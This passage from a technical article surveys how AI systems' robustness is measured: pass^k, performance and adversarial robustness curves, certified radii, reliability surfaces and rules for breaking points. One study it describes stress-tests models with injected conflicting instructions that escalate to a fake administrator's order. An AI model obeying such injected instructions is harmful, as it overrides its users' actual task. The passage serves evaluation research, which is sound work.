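A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A system that gives five different wrong answers to a question scores 1 on this formula and 0 on the consistency rate. Using few runs also inflates the score. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score over many such tasks is 0.2.

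Agreement is most useful where there is no correct answer. In the master's thesis *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) altered requests for film recommendations and questions about whether sharing certain information is appropriate, then measured how the outputs of three language models shifted. Grammatical rewrites had little effect. Typing errors and dialect moved the recommendations towards higher-rated, more generic films and the privacy ratings towards more restrictive values. An accuracy score could not have detected either change, because neither task has a correct answer.

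Lacalamita concludes that the shifts in recommendations grow with the intensity of the perturbation. But grammar, typing errors and dialect are different kinds of change, so comparing them doesn't give a performance curve for any one of them. Outputs also vary without any perturbation, so the shifts need to be compared with the variation across repeated runs of the original prompt. Even a shift well beyond that variation doesn't show that the new recommendations are worse.

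### Success on every run

A customer service system may get the same request from many people, and a company may need it to succeed every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed:

pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

Here p is the task's chance of success on a single run, and the formula assumes that runs of the same task are independent. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

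System A gets 88% of requests right at tier 3. The evaluator sent each request once, so nobody knows what would happen on a second attempt. The table gives three patterns that would all produce 88%.

| Pattern behind A's 88% | Mean accuracy | pass^5 | pass@5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has an 88% chance on each run | 88% | 53% | over 99.9% | 0.58 |
| 76% of requests always succeed, 24% succeed half the time | 88% | 77% | 99% | 0.76 |
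| 88% of requests always succeed, 12% always fail | 88% | 88% | 88% | 1.00 |

In the top row, pass^5 is 0.88⁵, or 53%. In the bottom row, pass^5 stays at 88%, because the requests that succeed once succeed every time. Under the formula's assumptions, a mean of 88% always puts pass^5 between these two values. If the same 12% of requests always fail, as in the bottom row, the company can look for what they have in common and send them to a person. If failures are random, as in the top row, they have no common feature to find, but trying again usually works, as long as someone can recognise a correct reply.

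System B has a mean accuracy of 90% at tier 3, so its pass^5 is between 59% and 90%. B has a higher mean accuracy than A, but would have a lower pass^5 if its failures were spread across tasks and A's occurred on the same tasks in every run.

The choice of measure can also change the breaking point. If the required level is 80%, A's mean accuracy becomes too low between four and eight errors per 100 characters. If its failures are scattered, its pass^5 is 82% on clean requests but already too low, at 77%, with one error. A required level means little without a stated measure and, for pass^k, a value of k. Evaluators who repeat the runs at every tier can also plot success against both k and intensity, as a "reliability surface".

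To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task at least k times. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 252 groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the fifth power gives 59%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

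The number of runs per prompt has a large effect on how safe a system looks. Broadwater counted the prompts on which a model never failed, first with three runs per prompt and then with up to 100. The share of failure-free prompts was lower with more runs for all four models. Some drop was inevitable, because a prompt with a 2% chance of failure per run has a 94% chance of producing no failures in three runs but only a 13% chance in 100. The models were just as safe in the longer test, which revealed failures that three runs would mostly have missed. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate itself changed little after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

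Repeated runs may not be fully independent. Broadwater warns that shared conditions on the provider's servers could make failures cluster. If they do, calculations that assume independence would overstate how precise the results are. For example, a temporary fault might affect all five runs if they were made within one minute, but not if they were spread over a month.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, doesn't reliably produce more failures either. In a preliminary test of Gemma 3N, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at temperature 0.8. Testing at a single temperature would not have shown this difference.

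### Fifteen agents under three kinds of disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues applied several of these measures to the same set of agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks of τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. The agents then faced three kinds of perturbation:

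- Rewording: GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of casual users, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor typing errors.
- Faults: each tool call had a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Changed formats: the tools returned the same data in a different form, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

For each kind of perturbation, Rabanser and colleagues calculated retained accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 under faults and changed formats, but scores varied much more under rewording, especially on GAIA. They suggest that a slight misreading does little damage on τ-bench because the agent has few valid actions, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search, after which the error grows.

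Milder faults may explain why agents cope with technical failures but stumble over wording, a result the paper calls counterintuitive. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before the agent sees any error. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the faults get past these retries, which is about 2% of all tool calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet no lasting fault on about four tasks in five. This could explain much of the near-perfect scores.

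The paraphrases were also uneven. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published paraphrase mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. If this raised an agent's overall accuracy above the baseline, the capped score would not show the gain.

The study defines four strengths of rewording and three of format change, but it reports results for only one strength of each and for one fault rate. Each model therefore has a single ratio for each kind of perturbation rather than a curve.

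Outcome consistency across repeated runs was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over the 24 months it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The researchers leave safety out of this average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high score.

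Rabanser and colleagues think reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They propose that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to live use, but they don't say what those levels should be.

Autonomy affects which measure to use as well as how much reliability is required. For a person who checks each reply and can ask again, the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A company that runs an agent unsupervised on the same kind of request all day needs something closer to pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If system A's failures at tier 3 occur at random, its pass@5 is nearly 100% and its pass^5 is 53%.

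## Comparing the curves of two systems

One system dominates another if its curve is higher at every tested intensity. The dominant system will get more requests right under any operating profile within the tested range, because its average accuracy is higher however the profile weights the intensities. A company could choose it without knowing how many typos its customers make.

The curves of A and B cross between two and four errors per 100 characters, so neither system is better at every error rate. A never leads by more than four points, while B's lead grows to 19 points at tier 5. The better choice therefore depends on the mix of error rates expected in use.

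A system can dominate another on one measure but not on a different one. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task while making some of their tool calls fail. Pass@3 (at least one success) stayed fairly stable, but pass^3 (three successes) fell by up to 24 points. Two agents whose pass@3 curves are nearly flat could therefore have pass^3 curves that cross.

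Evidence is mixed on how often perturbations change the ranking of systems. *Brittlebench* (2026) ranked six language models on each task before and after a perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a swap between two nearly equal models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared 23 models and found that their ranks hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the questions were reworded. But on SQuAD, a reading test, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th when the word choice changed, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the sentence structure changed.

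### What each summary leaves out

Evaluators who compare many systems usually reduce each curve to a single number. The table applies several common summaries to A and B.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at tier 1 | 95% | 92% | A |
| Success rate at tier 4 | 74% | 85% | B |
| Plain average over the six tiers | 82.8% | 86.7% | B |
| Area under the curve from 0 to 4 errors, as an average height | 92.6% | 91.1% | A |
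| Area under the curve from 0 to 16 errors, as an average height | 74.7% | 83.4% | B |
| Average slope from 0 to 16 errors, in points lost per error | 2.8 | 1.4 | B |

Comparing two systems' success rates at a single perturbation intensity leaves out the rest of their curves. That comparison may still be the right one for a company that knows its customers make about one error per 100 characters.

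The plain average depends on where the evaluator put the tiers. Three of the six tiers lie between zero and two errors, so an eighth of the range gets half the weight. ImageNet-C's mean corruption error averages over levels in the same way.

To get the area under the curve, the evaluator joins the points with straight lines, measures the area below them and divides by the width of the range. This corrects for the uneven spacing of the tiers, but it gives half of the weight to the stretch between eight and sixteen errors, which has test results only at its two ends. B's lead is 8.8 points by area and 3.8 by plain average.

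Area can also hide a poor baseline. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) measures the area between a classifier's curve and the accuracy of naive guessing. If the curve falls in a straight line, this area is a triangle:

area ≈ ½ × S × (A − N)

Here A is the clean accuracy, N is the accuracy of guessing, and S is the intensity at which the classifier does no better than guessing. One classifier had a clean accuracy of 90.9%, an S of about 0.03, and an area of 0.0124. Another had a clean accuracy of only 68.4%, but its S was about 0.07 and its area was 0.0197. The second classifier ranks higher by area, although it gets almost a third of unaltered images wrong.

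If both curves were straight lines, they would cross at an intensity of about 0.012. According to the paper, people generally can't see changes of up to 0.013, so nearly all of the second classifier's advantage would come from changes that people might notice.

The slope doesn't measure the height of the curve. A system that gets 40% of requests right at every tier has a slope of zero, which is better than B's. An average slope also doesn't show where the loss occurs. B has lost only two of its 22 points at four errors per 100 characters.

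The crossing point, at about three errors for A and B, is useful to a company that can estimate its customers' error rate, but it doesn't show how much better one system is than the other on either side. It is also hard to locate, because the systems perform almost equally near it. A's lead at tier 2 is four requests out of 200, so the systems would have been level there if A had got two fewer right and B two more. Fitted curves, such as the S-shaped Gompertz curve, can provide another index for ranking systems.

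### The argument for whole curves

Much of the case for plotting whole curves comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier fail. Each intensity tests the classifier against the worst change of that size or smaller, rather than a random one. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer objected to judging classifiers at a single intensity.

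Their argument begins with the usual definition of adversarial loss. At intensity ε, this is the share of inputs for which some change of size ε or less leads to a wrong answer:

L(ε) = P(the classifier is wrong on some x′ within distance ε of x)

The error rate under perturbations of size up to ε equals the ordinary error rate when ε = 0. Its definition leaves open the value of ε and the way of measuring distance, choices that Göpfert and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". A result for one choice may not hold for another.

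In an example from earlier work, each input has one feature that matches the right answer with a fixed probability, and many others that are only weakly related to it. A classifier that averages the weak features is highly accurate, but a small change to all of them at once overturns its answers. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is less accurate, but no change smaller than 1 affects it. The first classifier is therefore more accurate at ε = 0, and the second is more accurate at larger values of ε below 1.

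Since the definition gives no reason to prefer one value of ε over another, they conclude that researchers should treat robustness as a function of ε and plot it as a "robustness curve". This curve shows failures, so it rises where a performance curve falls.

The comparison also depends on how distance is measured. For images, common options include the largest change to any single colour value (written ℓ∞), the sum of all the changes (ℓ1) and the straight-line distance (ℓ2). Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, switching between these only stretches or compresses the horizontal axis. With a curved boundary, the shape of the plot can change. They placed a set of points at the same ℓ2 distance from a parabola. The points all failed at one intensity when intensity was measured by ℓ2, but in several steps when it was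 measured by ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

Göpfert and colleagues chose these tiny classifiers to show what can happen, and left deep networks for later work. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which covers 15 attack methods and 16 defended models, came to a similar conclusion from practice. It plots accuracy against the size of the change because results at a few chosen sizes may not reflect a model's full behaviour. In 2020, most new publications on adversarial robustness still compared classifiers at chosen sizes.

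Even when evaluators test at several fixed intensities, their choice of intensities can determine which classifier looks better. An adversarial performance curve can never rise with intensity, but it can otherwise take any shape. Suppose classifier P scores 90, 70, 65 and 45% at four increasing intensities, and classifier Q scores 80, 75, 60 and 50%. An evaluator who tested only the first and third intensities would find P better at both, while one who tested only the second and fourth would find Q better at both. Curves that produce this disagreement can be constructed for any two lists of intensities that don't overlap. This shows only that such disagreements are possible, and their practical importance depends on how real classifiers behave.

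### Rank changes among real image classifiers

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) tested 30 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 10 on ImageNet. RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard, ranks such models at one attack intensity for each type of distance. When the intensity varied, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

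In one pair of models tested on CIFAR-10, the first classified 70.3% of images correctly at the leaderboard's ℓ2 reference intensity, and the second 58.9%. But their curves crossed at a higher intensity, and the second model had a slightly larger area under the whole curve.

Still, a very small difference in accuracy can change a rank, so the number of places moved doesn't show how many changes were large. Under ℓ∞, the researchers observed only one pair of models whose curves crossed beyond the reference intensity. For ℓ∞ attacks, the ranking at the reference intensity therefore seems a fairly good guide to the ranking under stronger attacks.

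Developers can also train models specifically for a fixed test. The model that ranked first of 20 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks had been trained against them, and it ranked 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Its training was specific to a type of attack, but training could also be specific to an intensity. A classifier trained against changes of up to 8/255, meaning that no colour value moves by more than 8 of its 255 steps, might stay accurate up to that limit and fail soon after. A test at 8/255 alone would not reveal the drop.

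The meaning of an intensity also depends on the data set. If two images with different right answers are a distance d apart, the picture halfway between them is d/2 from each. A classifier can give that picture only one answer, so a change of size d/2 can make it wrong on at least one of the two images. The distance between classes therefore limits the intensity that any classifier can withstand.

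Picture size also affects the comparison. The reference intensity under ℓ2 is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. These intensities are nearly the same when spread evenly over all the colour values in a picture, at about 0.009 and 0.008 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, if the ImageNet pictures have the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

### Cost, range and the need for one number

Measuring a whole curve takes more requests. The evaluator of systems A and B sent each system 1,200 instead of 200. Adversarial tests can avoid much of this extra work. For each image, the evaluator searches once for the smallest change that causes an error. The system then counts as right on that image at every lower intensity and wrong at every higher one, so one search per image gives the whole curve.

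This doesn't work for random typing errors, because a system may fail on a request with four errors and succeed on a version with eight. Every tier therefore needs its own tests. Agents that take many steps per task are expensive to test, which is a reason to test fewer tiers.

A second objection is that the curve's endpoint can be as arbitrary a choice as a single intensity. This is a fair criticism, because A has the larger area if the range ends below about 5.6 errors per 100 characters, and B does if it ends above that. An evaluator could therefore choose a range that favors the system they prefer.

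Scionis and colleagues try to avoid the choice with the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest change that any model in their pool withstood. These values give the curve of an ideal model, which is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal curve, and the range ends where the ideal curve reaches zero.

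The pool of models now determines the endpoint, so no one has to pick an intensity. Adding one model that withstands very large changes on a few images could stretch the range and lower every other model's score. The researchers therefore fixed and published the pool, which keeps scores comparable but doesn't make the range more relevant to a particular use.

The third objection is that a buyer has to pick one system, and crossing curves don't show which one. But Göpfert and colleagues' argument applies to intensities chosen arbitrarily. It has little force against a company that compares A and B at two errors per 100 characters because its customers make about that many. A company with a mixture of customers can weight the tiers by real use. Scionis and colleagues also advise choosing between models based on the part of the curve where robustness matters for the task. The curves are most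 useful before the company picks an intensity or a weighting, because they show whether that choice will affect which system does better.

### Attack-based and certified curves

An attack-based curve gives an upper bound on the system's true accuracy at each intensity. The attack searches for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, but it may not find it. The image is then counted as correctly classified at some intensities where a change could cause an error. A longer search may lower the curve but cannot raise it.

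The error can be large. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one ImageNet model still classified 20.3% of images correctly at the ℓ2 reference intensity. Scionis and colleagues combined other attacks and lowered this to 16.8% with 4,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the model) per image and 15.5% with 12,000, though the true figure may be lower still. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was sometimes stronger. It reduced another model's accuracy to 32.2%, compared with 33.1% for the combined attacks.

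Two curves are comparable only if the attacks on both systems were about equally thorough. Šircelj and Skočaj (2020) raised a related problem with comparisons between attacks in *Accuracy-Perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*. Researchers had compared attacks that changed images by different amounts, although larger changes naturally cause more errors.

To fix this, they ran each of four attacks with many settings and plotted the classifier's relative accuracy against the size of the change. They took the lower edge of the resulting scatter of points as the worst case. One classifier beats another if its relative accuracy holds up under larger changes. People surveyed on the altered images did better than the classifiers. Because the vertical axis is relative accuracy, the plot doesn't show which classifier was better to begin with, a weakness it shares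 with any retained-accuracy measure.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new model with an established one. The evaluator first attacks the new model with only 4,000 queries per image. If the resulting curve is already below the established model's curve from 12,000 queries, the evaluator can reject the new model, since more queries would only lower its curve further. This correctly predicts the result of the full test, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve below the new model's. All the attacks in the pool rely on the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. A model whose gradients are obscured could therefore look more robust than it is.

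Certified curves have the opposite error. The most common method for large models is randomized smoothing. The evaluator adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p of at least one half under the noise, a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than a certain radius can alter the majority answer:

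R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a probability p of 90% gives a radius of 1.28, and 99% gives 2.33. The evaluator can't measure p exactly, so they estimate it cautiously from a limited number of noisy copies. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the result is a lower bound on the radius at a chosen confidence level.

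The certified curve plots, for each intensity, the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius larger than that intensity. The true curve can't be below it, apart from a small risk of error in the estimates. This guarantee doesn't extend to the original classifier without the noise. If someone also attacks the smoothed classifier, its true curve lies between the certified curve and the attack-based one. One classifier is demonstrably more robust than another at a given intensity if its certified curve is above the other's attack-based curve. If the ranges between their curves overlap, the comparison remains open.

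### How an area measure misled research on certification

Researchers often summarise a certified curve by the average radius, counting misclassified images as zero. This average equals the area under the curve, because an image with a radius of 0.5 adds to the curve's height at every intensity up to 0.5. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this summary can favour a useless classifier.

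One example compares two imaginary classifiers on a task with two equally common classes. The first is trivial: it always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time and noise never affects it. The second has a 90% probability of answering correctly under noise on every input. With 50 noisy copies per input, the trivial classifier had the larger average radius (0.565 against 0.544). With 100 copies, the second classifier had the larger one (0.756 against 0.750), and with 200, the trivial classifier did again (0.913 against 0.909). With more than 200 copies, the trivial classifier's average radius is always larger.

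This happens because the radius grows very quickly as p approaches 1. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 76% on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that newer training methods had increased the average radius while making classifiers worse on hard images. A face recognition system trained this way could recognize most people almost every time but consistently fail to recognize a few.

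Sun and colleagues also reviewed ten papers that claimed the best results so far with specially adapted models. Seven based the claim on average radius alone, and their models didn't have higher certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over all the images instead of the average radius, because the distribution would show any loss on the hard images.

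### Several stresses at once

Customers of systems A and B may mistype a request while the company's order database is timing out. Separate curves for typing errors and database faults don't show what happens when both occur, and simple calculations from the separate results can get the combined effect wrong. In Luo and colleagues' medical conversations, fabricated and withheld facts together lowered accuracy by more than one would predict from their separate effects. Xu and colleagues left combinations of their perturbations to future work.

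Gupta combines them in *ReliabilityBench*, a test of agents that handle scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The results form a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average pass^k at perturbation level ε and fault level λ

Here k is the number of runs that all have to succeed, ε is the strength of changes to a task's wording, and λ is the intensity of faults in the agent's tools. A performance curve is a slice through this surface along ε or λ, with the other two values fixed. One surface dominates another if it is higher at every combination of k, ε and λ. This condition is harder to meet than dominance on a single curve.

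Averaged over two types of agent and both fault levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs (155 of 160) with the original wording and 88.1% (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. With changed wording and faults together, Gupta reports a fall to 84.0%. The paper gives the starting point as 96.88%, with no faults and two runs per task, but that can't be right. Twenty tasks and two types of agent make 40 pairs of runs, and no whole number of successful pairs out of 40 gives 96.88%. The size of the combined effect is therefore uncertain.

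The test covers only a small part of the surface, with 20 tasks, two runs of each, three levels of wording and two levels of faults. GPT-4o was three successes behind Gemini at the baseline and one ahead at ε = 0.2, out of 160. The curves cross, but a difference of one run is no reason to prefer either model.

Gupta summarises the surface by its volume, the three-dimensional counterpart of the area under a curve. ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, has a volume of 0.900. Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures, has a volume of 0.875. The formula integrates ε and λ from 0 to 1, but the experiments stopped at 0.2 for both, so these numbers are probably averages over the tested combinations. Like an area, a volume doesn't show whether rewording, faults or the combination of the two lowered an agent's score.

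The degradation gradient is the slope of the surface in each direction. Under faults, success fell by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 points for Reflexion as λ rose from 0 to 0.2. Gupta reports slopes of −0.38 and −0.50 "per 0.1 λ", which are ten times too large. A loss of 0.10 over 0.2 is 0.50 per unit of λ, or 0.05 per 0.1. At the reported rate, Reflexion would have lost all its successes by λ = 0.2. The same two drops also appear in the results for changed wording. That may be a coincidence, or one set of results may have been reported for both.

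A slope along λ is hard to interpret even with the right units, because the mixture of faults changes with λ. The light setting includes timeouts, slow responses and empty responses. The medium setting replaces some of these with rate limits, incomplete data, changed data formats and outdated data. In separate tests at λ = 0.2, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when all the faults were timeouts and in 93.75% when all were rate limits, a difference of four runs out of 80. If that difference is real, part of any decline between the light and medium settings could come from harder faults rather than more of them.

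Gupta also defines a critical threshold, the point (k, ε, λ) at which success drops below an acceptable level. On a single curve this would be a breaking point, but a surface usually has many such points, which form a boundary. A system might meet a 90% requirement with heavily reworded requests and working tools, or with clean requests and frequent faults, but not with moderate amounts of both. A company would need to know the whole boundary near its own working conditions, which a grid with three levels of wording and two of faults can locate only very roughly.

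## Rules for finding where performance breaks down

Evaluators use several rules to decide where performance breaks down. The table applies five common ones to systems A and B, with any limits the rules set in brackets.

| Rule | System A breaks at | System B breaks at |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls below 90% | tier 3, with 88% | tier 4, with 85% |
| The error rate exceeds twice the baseline rate | tier 3, with 12% (8%) | tier 5, with 30% (16%) |
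| Accuracy falls below 80% of the baseline | tier 4, with 74% (76.8%) | tier 5, with 70% (73.6%) |
| Largest drop between neighbouring tiers | tier 5, with 23 points | tier 5, with 15 points |
| Accuracy falls below half of the baseline | not reached, 51% at tier 5 (48%) | not reached, 70% at tier 5 (46%) |

Depending on the rule, system A's performance breaks down at tier 3, 4 or 5, or at no tier, although every rule uses the same 1,200 requests. Performance usually crosses a rule's threshold between two tiers. With linear interpolation, A's error rate doubles at 2.4 typing errors per 100 characters, and its accuracy falls below 90% at 3.2 and below 80% of the baseline at 7.2. Each of these figures also has a sampling error.

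The 90% rule is absolute, meaning its limit is the same for every system. The other rules take their limits from the system's own results, so only the 90% rule can provide a reliability threshold, except by coincidence. But an absolute rule is a poor measure of robustness, because a system that scores 89% at every tier counts as breaking down at tier 0 even though typing errors don't affect its score.

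Doubling the error rate is a natural limit for a company whose staff correct failures by hand, since twice as many errors means twice as much work. As a general test, it penalizes systems with low baseline error rates. A counts as broken once its error rate passes 8%, which is B's error rate on clean requests. A system with a baseline error rate of 1% would count as broken just above 2%, even though it would still be far more accurate than A or B.

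The 80% rule has the opposite bias. It lets a system with a low baseline get much worse in absolute terms before it counts as broken, and if the baseline is low enough, the rule may never detect a failure. On a test with four answer options, a model with a 30% baseline would have to fall below 24% to count as broken, but guessing alone gives about 25%.

The largest-drop rule always finds a breaking point, even for a system that loses one point at one tier and nowhere else. It also ignores the height of the curve, so it places A's break at tier 5 even though A was already failing a quarter of its requests at tier 4. The result changes if the evaluator measures the drop per added error.

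### The psychometric function and its midpoint

Halving the baseline is a rough version of a much older measure from research on perception. In a typical experiment, a listener hears tones of different loudness and reports which ones they can hear. Psychologists then fit an S-shaped curve, called the psychometric function, to the share of correct responses. For accuracy that falls as a perturbation grows, the function can take this form:

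P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) × S(x)

P(x) is the probability of a right answer at intensity x, and S(x) is an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0. The guess rate, g, is the success rate once the perturbation has destroyed all the useful information, such as 25% on a question with four options. The lapse rate, l, is the failure rate with no perturbation. A human listener might lapse by pressing the wrong button. P(x) therefore falls from 1 − l to g, and its midpoint is the intensity at which it is halfway between the two.

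System A writes its own replies, so its guess rate is close to zero, and its lapse rate is 4%. Its midpoint is where accuracy reaches 48%, which is half of the baseline. A still gets 51% right at tier 5, so its midpoint is probably a little beyond the tested range. The midpoint equals half of the baseline only when guessing never works. If the same scores had come from four-option questions, the curve would level off at 25% and the midpoint would be at 60.5%, which A reaches at about 12.7 errors per 100 characters.

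Setting the lapse rate to zero can also distort the result, because it forces the fitted curve to start at 100%. A few failures on clean requests then pull the upper part of the fitted curve down and make the whole curve flatter than the true one.

The midpoint is popular because it is easy to estimate. An S-shaped curve is usually steepest near its middle, so a small error in the measured success rate there shifts the estimated intensity only slightly. But hardly anyone would accept a customer service system that gets 48% of requests right, which is the midpoint for a system with a baseline of 96%, and the midpoint alone doesn't determine performance at lower intensities. Suppose two systems have that baseline and a midpoint at 16 errors, but one curve is three times as steep as the other when the horizontal axis counts doublings of the number of errors. At eight errors, the system with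 the steeper curve could still get 91% right while the other gets 70%. A company that knows both the midpoint and the slope can calculate the breaking point for whatever success rate it requires.

### The Collapse Point

Golsefid used the 80% rule in the study of arithmetic problems whose severity scale appeared earlier. It started from 100 school problems and altered them in seven ways, or "families", with five levels in each. This produced 4,473 tests that passed the validity checks. The seven families are:

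- rewording the problem
- adding misspellings and other noise
- changing the layout
- inserting irrelevant but plausible sentences
- padding the problem with inessential material on the same topic
- adding instructions that conflict with the task
- making the question unanswerable, so that the right response is to refuse or point out the problem

The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion at level 1, with words such as "perhaps", to a supposed administrator's order at level 5.

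Four models answered every test: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, a small model that Golsefid ran locally. They also answered each original problem three times to establish a baseline. A model's Collapse Point in a family is the lowest level at which its accuracy is below 80% of that baseline. A dash in the table means the model's accuracy never fell below this threshold.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
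|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Limit (80% of baseline) | 78.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 57.8% |
| Rewording | – | – | – | – |
| Misspellings and noise | – | – | – | level 2 |
| Layout | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | level 1 | – |
| Padding | – | – | level 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

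GPT-4o-mini's baseline was only five points below Gemini's, but its performance collapsed after a few irrelevant sentences were added, while Gemini's held up at every level. Phi-4-mini showed the reverse pattern, holding up under irrelevant sentences and padding but collapsing early under misspellings. A company that knows what its users' messages look like could learn more from these separate results for each perturbation family than from a model's overall average.

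The table records only the first level at which accuracy is too low, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini recovered after its collapse at level 1. Accuracy can recover at a higher level, as it did with frosted-glass blur in Saxena and colleagues' test. Using the first failure is the cautious choice for a company, because there is no reason to trust a system beyond a level that it has failed.

Golsefid uses relative limits so that models of different ability can be compared. Under these limits, Phi-4-mini's accuracy can fall from 72% to 58% before it counts as collapsed, while o4-mini counts as collapsed just below 78%, which is still higher than Phi-4-mini's accuracy on unaltered problems. Under an absolute limit of 80%, Phi-4-mini would have failed at tier 0. A dash in its column is therefore not evidence that it is suitable for arithmetic.

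The different limits also affect the results for unanswerable questions, where Phi-4-mini appears to last longest. At level 3, which asks about values that nobody can know yet, the four models responded correctly between 36 and 74% of the time. Even 74% would have been too low to pass under the limits for o4-mini and Gemini. Under o4-mini's limit, Phi-4-mini would have collapsed at level 3 too. The comparison is also odd because it sets a model's refusal rate against its arithmetic accuracy, and these are different skills. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, also judged the refusals.

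### A cliff at level 5

In Golsefid's combined curve for each model, accuracy holds up fairly well through level 4 and then drops sharply. Between the baseline and level 5, it falls from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, from 94% to 46% for Gemini, from 89% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini and from 72% to 41% for Phi-4-mini. By the largest-drop rule, all four models would seem to have a breaking point at level 5.

Much of this sharp drop comes from the questions with impossible premises, which are at level 5 only because of how Golsefid numbered the unanswerable questions. Three of the models recognised such a premise only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer.

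Impossible premises can't account for all of the loss at level 5. Phi-4-mini recognised 47% of them, more than its overall accuracy at that level, so they raised its average. For the other models, the published figures allow a rough check. All the models answered the same tests, so impossible premises had the same weight in each model's score. That weight was at most about 38%, or o4-mini could not have reached 65% overall. Even at that weight, Gemini would have got only about 70% of the other level 5 tests right, and GPT-4o-mini about 62%. Conflicting instructions probably explain much of the remaining loss, since both models' accuracy collapsed on them.

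A combined curve like this has no useful breaking point, because a heavily misspelled problem, an administrator's order and an impossible question all appear at the same intensity on its horizontal axis.

### The knee and the doubling of error

Some evaluators look for the knee, where a curve bends from a gentle slope into a steep one. This method is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a percentage. The knee is hard to find for system A, which loses 1, 2, 5, 14 and 23 points at successive tiers, because the loss grows by nine points after tier 3 and by nine again after tier 4.

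With more closely spaced tests, an evaluator can fit a smooth curve first. Levene and Harris (2026) did this in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* for small neural networks trained on five data sets. They added random noise to the numerical inputs and raised its strength, σ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A σ of 1 means the noise varies as much as the input. At each step, they repeated the random draw many times and estimated the level below which the network's error stays with 95% probability. For the two data sets that involve predicting a quantity, they measured error as the average squared difference between predictions and true values (mean squared error). For the other three, they used a similar score based on the predicted probabilities of each class.

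They then divided this error by the error without noise and fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that rises faster at the start than it levels off at the end:

f(x) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(x − c)))

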